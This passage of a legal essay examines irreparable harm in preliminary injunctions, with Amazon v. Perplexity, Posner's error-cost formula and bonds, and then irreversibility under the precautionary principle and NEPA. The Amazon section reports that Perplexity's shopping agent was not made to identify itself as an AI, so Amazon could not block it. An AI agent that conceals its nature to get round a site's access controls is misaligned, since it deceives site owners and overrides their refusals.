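The sample is also narrow, because only about one in 200 patent cases filed in those years led to a published ruling on a preliminary injunction. Marie McKiernan counted more broadly, including design patents and many requests that ended in a default or an agreed judgment, and found that 41% of 490 motions succeeded. Neither figure necessarily holds outside patent law.

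Two of the study's three authors work for an economics consultancy, and they argue that economists routinely calculate many of the losses that courts call incalculable. They have a professional interest in saying so, but one of their examples is hard to dismiss. Olaplex, which held a patent on a method for bleaching hair, sought an injunction to keep L'Oréal out of the market. The judge eventually granted it, and the final discussion of irreparable harm was a single sentence that mentioned evidence of monetary and reputational harm. The judge treated this evidence as enough to show irreparable harm, though nobody had asked whether damages after a trial could have fully compensated Olaplex.

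### Amazon v. Perplexity

Courts have now applied these rules to an AI agent. Perplexity, an AI company, makes Comet, a web browser whose built-in agent, the Assistant, can shop for users. The Assistant takes screenshots on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for navigating the site. Amazon told Perplexity that it did not permit the Assistant in its store. Amazon could have blocked the Assistant if it had identified itself as an AI agent, but Perplexity chose not to have it do so.

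Amazon sued on November 4, 2025, under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (the federal anti-hacking law) and a similar California statute, and asked for a preliminary injunction the same day. It had sent its formal demand to stop only four days earlier, and the browser had been free to the public for about a month, so a judge would have had little reason to infer from any delay that the harm was bearable.

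Judge Maxine Chesney granted the injunction on March 9, 2026. PPC Land (2026) reports that she found irreparable harm mainly because Perplexity had made clear that it would carry on. Judges in her district had already held that continued unauthorised access after a formal demand to stop is irreparable harm. But proof that conduct will continue shows only that any harm it causes will continue, not what the harm is or why money could not repair it. In *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, the commentator McCarthy (2026) called her conclusions on harm and the other equitable factors "thin and largely circular".

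Amazon did have solid evidence of one loss. Its employees had spent many hours building tools to detect and block the Assistant, and that time cost well over the $5,000 that the federal statute requires. But staff time can be valued in dollars, so damages could cover the loss.

The Ninth Circuit vacated the injunction on August 4, 2026, and its first ground was the merits. Smith (2026), in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, wrote for a three-judge panel that the user, not Perplexity, accesses Amazon's computers, using the Assistant as a tool. Amazon was therefore unlikely to win under either statute.

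Smith acknowledged that Chesney might be right that a plaintiff who is likely to win a computer-access case has thereby shown likely irreparable harm. This concession is surprising after *Amoco* and *Monsanto*, since it leaves room for something very like a presumption in such cases. But Amazon had not shown that it was likely to win, so it could not rely on this reasoning. Smith called irreparable harm "a closer question", and the panel had to consider Amazon's two kinds of evidence.

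**Lost goodwill.** Amazon filed declarations that customers would have a worse experience because the Assistant might not choose the best price, delivery method or product. The panel compared this with an earlier case in which customs officers had detained goods that a company had promised to new customers with large orders. The damage to goodwill in that case was obvious because those customers would not get what they had ordered. A general decline in the quality of shopping was more abstract, and it was unclear whom customers would blame, since they had chosen to use the Assistant. Amazon might have done better with records of people who complained or closed their accounts after the Assistant bought them the wrong thing.

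Amazon said that several security researchers had confirmed the security dangers of Perplexity's product, and it filed an expert's declaration. Perplexity replied that the expert admitted he could not fully replicate the risks, and that it had since dealt with them. Only one of the risks in the declaration involved a shopping website, which was not Amazon's. The panel accepted that the declaration gave Amazon's fears some support, but found that support limited and at least partly offset by Perplexity's claimed improvements.

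Both kinds of evidence concerned what an agent like this might do, and neither included an example of the Assistant harming Amazon's business. Requiring such an example makes it hard to prove harm from a new product, which has had little time to do damage. But Amazon had already lost on the merits, so we can't tell from the ruling whether the weak evidence of harm alone would have defeated the injunction.

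The ruling is also not final. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) notes that the panel was judging Amazon's chances on the evidence so far. Amazon asked the court to reconsider (MediaPost, *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban*, 2026), but the court left the ruling in place on September 10 (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). The panel had left open whether different facts could show that Perplexity controls the Assistant closely enough to be the one gaining access. Amazon has since amended its complaint to allege that Perplexity's own servers contradict what the company told the Ninth Circuit (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026).

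## How do courts weigh irreparable harm on both sides?

An injunction can itself do permanent harm, much as an approval gate can stop an agent needlessly. In 1985 Hospital Products, a small manufacturer of surgical staplers, tried to drop its American distributor, American Hospital Supply, the world's largest distributor of medical supplies. The distributor sued, and a federal judge ordered Hospital Products to keep honouring the contract until trial. Two months later Hospital Products filed for bankruptcy and blamed the injunction. If the injunction did cause the bankruptcy, and Hospital Products was right about the contract, a win at trial might come too late to save the company.

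Posner's opinion on appeal in *American Hospital Supply Corporation v. Hospital Products Limited* (1986) is the best-known account of how a judge should compare the two sides' harms.

### The cost of each mistake

Posner drew on a 1978 article by the legal scholar John Leubsdorf, who argued that a judge who doesn't yet know who is right should minimise the irreparable harm that a wrong guess would do. There are two ways to guess wrong. The judge may refuse an order to a plaintiff who later wins, and the cost of that mistake is the irreparable harm the plaintiff suffers in the meantime, *Hp*. Or the judge may restrain a defendant who was entitled to go ahead, at a cost of *Hd*. If *P* is the chance that the plaintiff will win at trial, a refusal is a mistake with probability *P* and an order is a mistake with probability 1 − *P*. So the judge should grant the order if

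*P* × *Hp* > (1 − *P*) × *Hd*

Harm from a correct decision doesn't count on either side. A defendant whom the court rightly restrains may lose money, but Bray points out that this is the cost of following the law.

Suppose a plaintiff has a 40% chance of winning and will permanently lose $500,000 without an order, while the order would permanently cost the defendant $200,000. The expected cost of refusing is 0.4 × $500,000, or $200,000, and the expected cost of granting is 0.6 × $200,000, or $120,000, so the judge should grant the order even though the plaintiff will probably lose the case. With these harms, an order is justified whenever the plaintiff's chance of winning, *P*, is above *Hd* / (*Hp* + *Hd*), which is about 29%. If the harms were equal, the threshold would be 50%, and the judge would side with whoever is more likely to win.

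Only irreparable harm counts, so making a loss recoverable removes it from the calculation. If the plaintiff posts a bond guaranteeing $150,000 of the defendant's loss, $50,000 of irreparable harm remains. The defendant's side is then 0.6 × $50,000, or $30,000, against the same $200,000 on the plaintiff's side. The threshold for *P* drops to about 9%.

Posner treated the public interest factor as harm to other people, which he added to whichever side it fell on. Hospital Products argued that the order would hurt hospitals. Without it, the company said, its distributor would have started selling its own staplers, giving buyers three manufacturers to choose from instead of two. That harm belonged in *Hd*, but the company offered no evidence that losing a third competitor would do real damage.

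Posner also thought that some irreparable harms were worse than others. The distributor was holding between $10 million and nearly $30 million worth of unsold staplers, which dealers might now be reluctant to buy. Its loss was hard to measure, but this didn't trouble Posner much, because he thought a court that has to guess is as likely to award too much as too little. He was more concerned that Hospital Products was insolvent and might never pay. Lichtman (2007) argues in *Irreparable Benefits* that courts tend to guess too low, because the rules of evidence count against speculative losses.

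### Bonds from either side

In federal court, Rule 65(c) requires a plaintiff who obtains a preliminary injunction to post security. Crouch (2026), in *The Risk of a Preliminary Answer*, explains how this works. The plaintiff usually pays an annual premium, a small percentage of the bond's value, to a company that promises to pay up to a fixed amount. If the defendant turns out to have had the right to do what the order prohibited, it can claim whatever losses it can prove. The plaintiff must then reimburse the company.

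The parties fight over the size of the bond because it caps what the defendant can recover, and without a bond the defendant generally can't recover anything. When the drug company Apotex launched a generic version of Plavix in 2006, a judge halted sales and set the bond at $400 million, although Apotex had asked for $4 billion.

Bray notes that judges often ignore the bond requirement. The trial judge in *Otsuka America Pharmaceutical, Inc. v. Hetero Labs Limited* (Federal Circuit, 2026) did so when he granted an injunction to keep Hetero's generic drug off the market without requiring a bond from Otsuka. He called Hetero's risk of loss speculative and worried that a bond of several million dollars would discourage people from going to court. The Federal Circuit upheld the injunction by two votes to one, but all three judges agreed that Otsuka had to post a bond. They applied the law of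 the Third Circuit, where a judge can almost never waive the bond for an order that stops a business from making money, although other circuits let the judge set it at zero.

The trial judge's two reasons are hard to reconcile. If Hetero was unlikely to lose much, it would be unlikely to prove a large claim, so the bond would have cost Otsuka little more than the premium. But if Hetero stood to lose a lot, waiving the bond made all of that loss irreparable.

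A defendant can avoid the order with a no-injunction bond. In *American Middlings Purifier Co. v. Christian et al*, an 1877 dispute over a patented way of making flour, a federal court in Minnesota ordered an injunction unless the defendants gave a bond. Suppose the defendant in the worked example guarantees $400,000 of the plaintiff's $500,000 loss, and the plaintiff posts nothing. The expected cost of refusing the order falls to $40,000, below the $120,000 expected cost of granting it, so the judge should now refuse. If both sides post their bonds, refusing has an expected cost of $40,000 and granting $30,000. The judge should again grant the order, but a wrong guess would matter far less than it would without the bonds.

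Bonds favour whoever can afford one, and they pay only in money, and only later. Posner conceded that the distributor's $5 million bond might pay out too late to save Hospital Products, but answered that the company should have asked for a bigger one. This answer is weak because a bigger bond would have paid out no sooner.

### Separate requirements or a sliding scale

The plaintiff with a 40% chance of winning gets an order under the formula but would fail in a court that requires proof of each of the four *Winter* factors, because success on the merits is unlikely, however lopsided the harms are. Requiring each factor separately can also defeat a plaintiff with a strong case. Suppose *P* is 80%, *Hp* is $100,000 and *Hd* is $200,000. The formula gives $80,000 against $40,000, so the judge should grant the order. But a court that weighs the balance of equities separately would find that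 it favours the defendant, whose potential harm is larger.

A plaintiff who meets both separate requirements would also get the order under the formula, because *P* × *Hp* must be larger than (1 − *P*) × *Hd* whenever *P* is above one half and *Hp* is larger than *Hd*. But a court that insists on both requirements will refuse some plaintiffs who qualify under the formula.

Many courts have instead used a sliding scale, on which a stronger case on the merits makes up for a weaker showing of harm, and vice versa. A common version lets a plaintiff who can't show likely success still get an order by raising "serious questions" about the merits and showing that the harms tip decidedly in the plaintiff's favour. This test is a coarser version of the formula. It would help the plaintiff with a 40% chance of success only if the judge decided that harms of five to two tip decidedly in the plaintiff's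 favour.

Federal appeals courts have disagreed about the sliding scale since *Winter*. *Preliminary Injunctions in Public Law* (Lynch, 2023) reports that several kept the serious-questions version, while the Fourth and Tenth Circuits gave it up, though the Tenth's decisions conflict. Lynch thinks the courts that gave it up misread *Winter*, which was about how likely the harm must be and mentioned the merits only in passing.

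He illustrates the problem with a timber sale in a national forest. Emails showing that officials knew their environmental study was deficient may not reach the plaintiffs until many months into the lawsuit. A judge who requires likely success at the outset will refuse the injunction, and the loggers may have cut the trees by the time the emails emerge. The choice of test mattered in 2021, when abortion clinics asked the Supreme Court to block a Texas law that banned most abortions after about six weeks. The Court accepted that the clinics had raised serious questions about whether the law was constitutional, but refused because they had not made a strong showing that they were likely to win. Under a sliding scale, it would then have had to compare the harms.

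A flexible test also gives individual judges more power. Lynch accepts that judges will balance the factors in ways that reasonable people dispute, and relies on appeals to correct the worst decisions. Appeals are a weaker safeguard when the harm will be complete before a court can hear them.

### Orders that the judge can change

Bray's 2026 article still compares the two mistakes but adds that the judge will know more later. He says the judge should consider the harm from inaction, the harm from action and the prospect of learning.

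To estimate the harm of not issuing an order, the judge identifies the final remedy that might be lost, how much irreparable harm its loss would cause, and how likely the court is to need it. That likelihood depends on both who will win and which remedy the court would grant. For example, a house buyer may ask for an order that stops the seller from selling to someone else, but there is little reason to keep the house available if the court would award the buyer only money after trial. The judge also estimates the irreparable harm that the order itself would do to the defendant, the court and other people, again adjusting for how likely it is.

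The third item has no counterpart in the formula. A judge who grants or refuses a preliminary injunction can reconsider as the lawsuit produces documents, testimony and better legal argument. Events outside the court can also provide evidence. Suppose several companies challenge a new regulation that they say will ruin them, and the agency says that compliance is cheap. If the judge blocks the regulation only for the companies that sued, everyone can see how it affects the others. Blocking it for everyone would prevent that. This evidence is most useful when the rule is new, because little is left to learn about a rule that has been in force for decades.

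For this reason, Bray wants judges to issue more orders that expire after a set period, and to ask the parties to propose milestones for revisiting them. He also suggests phasing an order in, so the parties can gather facts before it takes effect. He sees no justification for the usual practice, in which the judge decides once and the order runs until judgment.

Bray gives two reasons for counting only harms that the winner could not recover after trial. These harms usually happen or begin before judgment, so the judge can predict them with more confidence. They are also the only harms that threaten the final remedy, which he thinks the injunction exists to protect.

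*Rethinking Preliminary Remedies* (Brooks, 2023) summarises Ofer Grosskopf and Barak Medina's objection that compensation often only changes who bears a loss. If an injunction idles a factory for a year and the plaintiff's bond pays the owner, the owner is no worse off, but the goods the factory would have made are still lost. Bray's second reason answers this objection only if one accepts his view of what the injunction is for. A judge who follows him could approve an order that causes more loss than it prevents, as long as someone pays compensation for that loss.

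He also warns judges against a "zero tolerance hunt" for every harm that might occur during a lawsuit, because it would take too long and lead to too many errors. If the court could still give a good enough remedy without an injunction, the judge should do nothing. Otherwise, the judge should look for an order that is good enough and stop there.

Under Bray's approach, judges would give the merits less weight than most American courts do. A judge should refuse an injunction if there is no serious legal question, and otherwise use the merits only to estimate how likely each harm is. Bray argues that early predictions of who will win are unreliable, and that judges who announce one in public tend to stick to it. He quotes Judge Michael Mosman, who observed in a logging case that both sides agreed loggers would clear more than 1,600 acres without an injunction, while the merits were largely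 guesswork.

Lichtman disagrees. He considers the merits the most reliable of the judge's estimates, because courts are good at evaluating legal arguments and irreparable harm is by definition hard to quantify. The two scholars seem to be talking about different predictions, since a judge can often tell that something permanent is about to happen without knowing how bad it will be. Mosman's parties, for example, agreed about the acres but disagreed about how losing them would affect the environment. Bray's advice therefore works best when permanent harm threatens only one side. When it threatens both, the judge has to compare the harms, and Lichtman's doubts are harder to dismiss.

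### Irreparable benefits

Lichtman's main complaint is that the formula counts only half of each mistake. A wrongful order harms the defendant, but it may also give the plaintiff a gain that no court can later take back. A wrongful refusal can do the same for the defendant. He adds both gains, *Bp* for the plaintiff's and *Bd* for the defendant's:

*P* × (*Hp* + *Bd*) > (1 − *P*) × (*Hd* + *Bp*)

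Suppose that in the original example, without bonds, a wrongful order would give the plaintiff $400,000 in unearned profit and a wrongful refusal would give the defendant $100,000. The expected cost of refusing the order rises to 0.4 × $600,000, or $240,000, and the expected cost of granting it rises to 0.6 × $600,000, or $360,000, so the judge should now refuse.

A windfall from a wrong ruling can do harm by changing other people's incentives. In Lichtman's example, a company holds a patent on a chemical process and asks a judge to stop a rival's research. If the judge wrongly refuses, the rival gains from research it had no right to do, and other firms have less reason to find a way around a patent instead of infringing it. If the judge wrongly grants the order, patent holders learn that they can get months without competition by filing even a doubtful lawsuit.

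A more technical objection is that he counts the same thing twice. When two people dispute $20, one person's wrongful gain is exactly the other's wrongful loss. In that case *Bd* equals *Hp* and *Bp* equals *Hd*, both sides of the inequality double, and the answer stays the same. Lichtman agrees, but thinks irreparable gains and losses rarely match so closely. A few months of protection may be worth far more or far less to the patent holder than the lost research is worth to the rival.

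Lichtman's correction seems right in principle, but the judge must then estimate two more quantities, which are as hard to estimate as the first two. Lichtman accepts this, which is one of his reasons for giving the merits more weight.

### Whose values go into the sum?

Brooks thinks judges should not weigh these harms at all. In one of his examples, a woman says she inherited a piece of farmland and a man says he bought it. She is more attached to the land than he is, but her attachment is irrelevant under property law and will not affect the final judgment. But if the judge gives her the land until trial because losing it would hurt her more, the parties will live for perhaps two years under a rule that no legislature or court has adopted for deciding who owns land.

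In a similar case in Oklahoma in 2005, the Fort Sill Apache Tribe wanted to open a casino, and the Comanche Nation claimed that it controlled gaming on the land. The judge left the treaty and federal regulations at the center of the dispute for later and blocked the casino, because the risk of crime and the Comanches' loss of authority outweighed the Apaches' lost income. Brooks calls this kind of reasoning "freelance efficiency analysis", but admits that he found no clear case of a court saying that other factors had overridden its best guess about the merits. He thinks judges instead declare the merits close and then decide based on the harms.

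The usual defence of weighing harms is that the judge doesn't yet know who is right. Brooks replies that judges are often unsure after a full trial too, yet they aren't allowed to decide by comparing harms then. He accepts that a preliminary decision is different because it can be changed. He imagines a prisoner who raises a new argument against the death penalty just before his execution. Even if the judge thinks there is a 60% chance that she will reject the argument, she should postpone the execution, because she can lift a postponement later but cannot undo an execution. Brooks thinks judges should consider only the merits and how much room each choice leaves to change course (its option value). In many disputes, including the one over the farmland, he expects the choices to be about equally reversible, so the judge would decide the merits on the evidence so far.

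Leubsdorf had suggested a milder solution, in which judges take the interests they weigh from the law governing the dispute. Brooks doubts that judges would do this well. In a 1978 case about a ban on hunting bowhead whales, the appeals court in Washington considered whether Alaskan Inupiat would have enough to eat, but it gave no weight to the hunt's place in their culture when balancing the interests.

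Brooks's criticism is most persuasive for harms like crime near a casino, which may have had nothing to do with the treaty. It is weaker when the threatened harm is the destruction of the thing in dispute. For example, a judge isn't imposing a policy about oaks by stopping someone from felling one until the court decides who owns it.

### Numbers that nobody has

Posner never put figures into his formula. Nobody had calculated the distributor's loss, and he said the factors usually can't be quantified. He offered the formula as a summary of what judges already did, not as a new legal standard. But Luther Swygert, in dissent, accused the majority of rewriting the law of preliminary injunctions, and Mullenix, in *Burying (With Kindness) the Felicific Calculus of Civil Procedure*, called the project "an abomination in theory and practice".

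Laycock, whom Bray quotes, finds the formula helpful because it shows how the factors relate, but denies that any of them is a single number, even in theory. He sees a plaintiff's harm as a range of possible developments, each with its own probability.

A judge can often use ranges instead of exact figures, though. In the original example, the order is justified if *P* is above 29%. If *P* is 40%, it is justified for any *Hp* above $300,000. A judge who is unsure whether those thresholds are met at least knows which estimate to question.

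This doesn't help when the two harms have no common unit, such as an old forest on one side and a sawmill's wages on the other. Laycock suggests that judges use rough grades instead. They can tell a strong case from a weak one, and harm that a court could later reverse from harm that money would compensate poorly or hardly at all.

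## How do environmental rules define irreversible damage?

An official deciding on a new pesticide or a mine may face a harm that nobody has yet seen, whereas in a lawsuit at least one party can usually describe the harm it fears. In June 1992, governments at a United Nations conference in Rio de Janeiro adopted a rule for that situation, Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which is the best-known version of the precautionary principle. *Ecologically Sustainable Development in New South Wales* (Biscoe, 2007) reproduces the text. Where there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage", governments may not use "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental degradation.

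Article 3(3) of the UN climate convention, a binding treaty from the same conference, repeats the condition almost word for word. It adds that climate policies should be cost-effective "so as to ensure global benefits at the lowest possible cost". Both rules remove only one excuse for delay, so a government can still wait for other reasons. Neither rule names a measure that a government must take.

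Neither text defines "irreversible", although the word helps determine when the rule applies. In *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (2008), the legal scholar Sunstein complains that irreversibility remains poorly defined despite its large role in environmental protection.

### Recovery time and lost choices

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science, calls a change irreversible on a given time scale if natural recovery would take substantially longer than that. Anyone who uses this definition has to choose the time scale first. If a polluted lake would take forty years to clean itself, the pollution is irreversible for a fishing business with a ten-year loan, but a water authority that plans two centuries ahead could call it reversible. The definition counts only natural recovery, so it ignores whether people could clean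 the lake sooner.

In 1974 the French economist Claude Henry defined a decision as irreversible if it greatly narrows, for a long time, the choices available later. Flooding a valley behind a dam rules out farming it or leaving it wild, whereas leaving it alone this year rules out very little. The definition applies to decisions rather than to changes in nature, and it has the advantage of covering decisions of any kind. But it counts lost choices even if nobody would have wanted them.

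Under the European Union's rules on environmental impact assessment, national authorities decide case by case whether to require a full assessment for many types of project. They must consider how reversible a project's effects would be, along with the probability, duration and frequency of those effects. An effect that is hard to reverse makes an assessment more likely but does not require one by itself.

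### Does time make everything irreversible?

Sunstein accepts that everything that happens is irreversible in one sense, because time runs one way. If Jones plays tennis this afternoon instead of working, he never gets the afternoon back. If the government delays an Alaskan oil project for five years, nobody can have the oil when it would otherwise have arrived. A sceptic could conclude that no definition of irreversible damage will help.

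He argues that whether an act is irreversible depends on how one describes it. If the description includes everything about the act, down to when it happened, every act is irreversible. But people who worry about irreversible environmental damage mean a large change for the worse that is permanent or nearly so.

One reading is that irreversible damage calls for special precautions only when the loss is also large. Sunstein notes that losing a wisdom tooth or a tiny forest with no wildlife is irreversible but calls for no such precautions. On this reading, irreversibility makes a serious harm worse but has little importance of its own. That is hard to reconcile with the "or" in "serious or irreversible", which would let a trivial but permanent loss trigger the rule. It also differs from the Canadian test for irreparable harm, which disregards the harm's size.

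The political philosopher Spiekermann (2022), in *Irreversible loss*, also thinks a sensible definition can avoid the objection. In an earlier talk, *Irreversible Losses* (2019), he compared the Great Barrier Reef with a local pond. Filling in the pond may be just as irreversible as losing the reef, but it worries people much less. Spiekermann infers that we need a theory of what will be valuable to future generations, as well as a definition of irreversibility. We don't know how those generations will want to live, which he considers a reason to avoid narrowing their options.

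The pond is harder to dismiss, though, because nobody knows what people will value in the future, and they might miss it. But a town that preserved every pond would have trouble building anything, so somebody has to guess which ones later generations would miss.

### What waiting is worth

Sunstein thinks people who emphasise irreversibility have one of two concerns. Economists care about option value, the value of keeping a choice open until people know more, while environmental ethicists worry about losing something unique.

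The economic idea owes much to a 1974 article by Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher. They imagined officials who must either preserve a virgin redwood forest for recreation or open it to clear-cut logging. If the officials can't yet tell what each choice is worth, they should count the loss of options as a cost of logging. Fisher later gave three conditions for this extra value:

- the future costs and benefits are uncertain;
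- the uncertainty is likely to shrink with time; and
- at least one of the choices is irreversible.

Bray's advice that judges consider what they will learn during a lawsuit relies on the second condition.

Suppose that developing a forest is worth 100. Keeping it will prove to be worth either 0 or 180, with equal odds, and a study due next year will show which. An official who has to decide now should develop the forest, because keeping it is worth only 90 on average. An official who can wait will keep the forest if the study shows 180 and develop it if the study shows 0. The average result of waiting is

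½ × 180 + ½ × 100 = 140

The option to decide next year is therefore worth 40, because waiting avoids one mistake. Half the time, the official who develops now destroys a forest worth 180 to gain 100. That is a net loss of 80, and half of 80 is 40.

The calculation assumes that delay causes no loss, that the study is always right, that nobody can restore a cleared forest, and that the chance to develop will still exist next year. It also assumes that the official considers only average outcomes and can measure both uses of the forest on one scale. The table changes one of the first four assumptions at a time.

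| Change to the example | Deciding now yields | Waiting yields | Gain from waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 140 | 40 |
| Delay cuts the value of developing to 80 | 100 | 130 | 30 |
| The study is right only three times in four | 100 | 117.5 | 17.5 |
| People can fully restore the forest for 30 | 125 | 140 | 15 |
| The developer leaves for good unless approved this year | 100 | 90 | −10 |

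If people can restore the forest for 30, the official can develop it now and reverse the decision if the study shows 180. The official then gets 100 half the time and 150 (180 minus 30) the other half, so waiting gains much less. If restoration were free, waiting would gain nothing. Sunstein similarly suggests that reversibility may be a continuum, and that what matters is the cost of reversal.

Economists also call spending irreversible to the extent that the buyer cannot recover the money. Buying office equipment, for example, is partly irreversible because the equipment usually resells for far less than its price.

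Keeping a choice open can also be a mistake. Sunstein points out that regulators may want to bind themselves in advance because they expect interest groups or their own short-sightedness to distort a later decision. An official who thinks loggers will control the forest agency by next year has a reason to protect the forest permanently now, before the study is finished.

### Losses with no substitute

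Option value depends on having something left to learn. If officials were certain that a dam would wipe out a rare species of fish, they would gain nothing by waiting for more information. Many people would still object that the loss was irreversible, meaning that nothing could replace the fish.

Sunstein calls such losses incommensurable, meaning that people do not value the thing in the same way as money or other goods. They do not value it infinitely, since they will pay only a limited amount to protect an endangered species, just as they take only some precautions for their children. But he argues that the species is not interchangeable with the amount they would pay. Similarly, someone who values a wild river for its origins and history may not accept an artificial watercourse as a replacement, however good the copy.

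Uniqueness is closer to irreparable harm than to irreversibility in the ordinary sense, because uniqueness and irreparable harm both depend on whether money could buy a replacement. In the Alaskan oil exploration case, the US Supreme Court remarked that money can seldom make up for environmental injury. Sunstein reads this as implicitly recognizing that the two are incommensurable.

Sunstein thinks option value best fits climate change and uniqueness best fits species extinction. Uniqueness is harder for an official to apply, because it does not show how much to spend on protection. He concedes that it suggests a way of thinking about the choice but no particular rule.

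### From principle to test

Australian legislatures wrote the precautionary principle into many statutes and left judges to work out what it required. In 1994 one judge called the principle a political aspiration and thought it might prove unworkable. The most detailed answer came in a 2006 dispute about a mobile phone signal, *Telstra v Hornsby*.

Telstra, a telephone company, wanted to put two antennas on the roof of a club in Cheltenham, a Sydney suburb with poor coverage. Residents feared the radiation would damage their health, and the local council refused permission against its own officers' advice. Telstra appealed to the New South Wales Land and Environment Court, which could decide the application afresh. *Getting connected with the precautionary principle* (Bateman and Cashmere, 2006) summarises the judgment of the court's chief judge, Brian Preston.

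Preston held that the principle applies only when two conditions are both present:

1. there is a threat of serious or irreversible environmental damage; and
2. there is scientific uncertainty about that damage.

The first condition requires scientific evidence of the threat, not just fear. Preston listed seven factors that could help a decision-maker judge how serious or irreversible the threat is. They include the area affected, the size and duration of the effects, whether anyone could manage them, and whether public concern has a rational basis. Another is reversibility, including how long, difficult and expensive a reversal would be. An official can ask an engineer or a biologist about these details, which makes this factor more useful than the bare word "irreversible" in the Rio declaration.

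If the first condition is met but there is no considerable uncertainty, the official should take ordinary preventive measures against a known danger. If both conditions are met, the burden of proof shifts to the developer, and the official must assume that the threat is real unless the developer shows that it does not exist or is negligible.

The response must then be proportionate, a point the Tasmanian judge Estcourt (2014) stresses when he discusses the case in *The precautionary principle, the coast and Temwood Holdings*. The official may approve the project with conditions instead of refusing it, and must consider other interests besides the environment. Preston also recommended adaptive management, in which a project goes ahead under monitoring and its managers adjust it as they learn more.

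The precautionary principle did not help the residents of Cheltenham, although the case produced the leading Australian explanation of it. The expert evidence was that radiation from the antennas "would not conceivably cause any adverse biological health effect", so the first condition was not met and the principle did not apply. Preston granted permission with conditions, according to UNEP, the UN's environment programme.

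The two conditions are in tension, because an official needs enough evidence to take the threat seriously but not enough to settle what it would do. Both were met in a 1993 case, in which a council wanted to build a road through the habitat of the endangered Giant Burrowing Frog and needed a licence to disturb the frog. The road could clearly harm frogs living in its path, but scientists knew too little about the species' population or behaviour to say how badly it would suffer. Justice Stein refused the licence because so little was known.

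Officials also have to decide whether the first condition is met. Schuijers (2023), in *Responding to Ecological Uncertainty in the Context of Climate Change*, discusses a 2022 ruling about a mining company's plans for a waste storage facility in a Tasmanian rainforest. The official had identified threats to the Tasmanian masked owl but had not decided whether they were serious or irreversible. The judge held that the official had failed to take account of the precautionary principle.

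Schuijers doubts that the burden of proof shifts to the developer. The precautionary principle applies only when the science is uncertain, so a developer can hardly be expected to prove that there is no risk, and in practice courts have not insisted on such proof. She thinks it is clearer to say that the principle lowers the standard of proof for whoever alleges the threat. That person must show that the threat is uncertain and either serious or irreversible, but not that the damage will happen. The official must then take some precaution, but has a fair amount of freedom to choose which one. Her interpretation seems closer to what judges do, though it also means developers have to prove less, and they usually know most about their own projects.

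Adaptive management has a weakness too, because monitoring cannot prevent irreversible damage when the first sign of it is the damage itself. In one of Schuijers's examples, the warning came before underground mining began. A Queensland court had applied the principle to the Adani Group's Carmichael coal mine and concluded that mining could start even though important facts about its effect on nearby springs were unknown. Later modelling predicted an effect above the acceptable limit, and the state barred underground mining until the company could show that it was complying with its approval.

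### Can precaution forbid everything?

Critics say that the precautionary principle can forbid both an action and its alternative. Sunstein gives the example of climate policy, where cutting fossil fuel use reduces one irreversible risk but may increase reliance on nuclear power, which has irreversible risks of its own. Companies also can't recover the money they spend on cutting emissions if the cuts prove unnecessary. Some economists have used option value to argue for spending less until more is known, while others have used it to argue for early cuts.

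The proposed Northern European Enclosure Dam would present the same problem on a huge scale. Doorn (2025), in *Assessing risk management interventions from the perspective of intergenerational justice*, describes a plan for two barriers, one between France and England and the other between Scotland and Norway. They would protect more than 25 million people from rising seas, but would irreversibly change the North Sea, eventually turning it into a freshwater lake. Without the dam or some other protection, people could permanently lose their homes and much of their cultural heritage. An official therefore could not decide whether to build the dam simply by trying to avoid irreversible damage.

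The forest example has a smaller version of this difficulty. If the developer will leave for good unless the official approves the project this year, refusing is irreversible too. Waiting then means keeping the forest, which is worth 90 on average, so the official should approve the project.

Australian judges have said that the precautionary principle requires caution but does not forbid all risk. Estcourt quotes a 1997 judgment that the principle "does dictate caution, but it does not dictate inaction", and that it will not generally dictate one specific course of action. In an earlier case, a judge applied the principle to a power station that would emit carbon dioxide and approved the station with conditions after considering its other environmental benefits.

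Sunstein proposes comparing how likely and how large the losses are on each side. He thinks the irreversible losses from climate change justify irreversible spending to reduce emissions. Doorn cites the energy scholar Benjamin Sovacool, who similarly warns against rejecting an action solely because it creates a different risk for other people.

These replies answer the objection, but they make the principle much less distinctive. An official who compares the losses on both sides is doing roughly what a judge does under Posner's formula. The principle still prevents that official from treating an unproven harm as if it were zero. It can also justify paying extra for a reversible choice, if there is something to learn and the other choice is harder to undo.

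The other common complaint is that governments use precaution to protect their own industries. The European Union banned imports of beef from cattle treated with growth hormones, citing a risk to health. The United States and Canada challenged the ban at the World Trade Organization, whose appeals body ruled against the EU in 1998. It held that the precautionary principle did not excuse the EU from basing the ban on a risk assessment.

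Defenders of precaution can reply that such safeguards already exist. Under the climate convention, countries should not use climate measures as disguised restrictions on trade, and Preston's test requires scientific evidence and a proportionate response. But requiring evidence cannot reveal a government's motives. The appeals body found the EU's risk assessment inadequate, but it also overturned an earlier finding that the beef ban was a disguised restriction on trade.

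## When must environmental review come before a commitment?

The precautionary principle covers how officials should treat an unproven harm, but not how early in a project they must look for one. In the United States, the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), in force since 1970, fills part of this gap. It requires environmental impact statements, like the one the plaintiffs in *Winter* said the Navy owed. A statement must report, among other things, any "irreversible and irretrievable commitments" of resources that the agency's action would involve. In 2023 Congress narrowed this requirement to federal resources.

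The US Forest Service's handbook gives "irreversible" and "irretrievable" different meanings. Mining a deposit of ore is irreversible, because nobody can put the ore back. If the service turns a forest into a ski area, it could later close the slopes and replant, but the timber that would have grown there while the slopes were open is irretrievable. The closed online shop's lost sales are irretrievable in the same sense.

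NEPA does not stop an agency from doing damage that it has properly studied, so its protection depends heavily on when the study is done. A study of a forest is little use after the trees have been cut down. Judges have read the reporting duty to require that the agency finish its review before it makes the commitment.

### The oil leases

Oil companies develop federal land in stages. A company leases the land, explores it, applies for permission to drill and, if it finds enough oil, starts production. Many leases never lead to a well. Agencies wanted to postpone the full environmental review until a company proposed a particular well, when there would be something definite to study.

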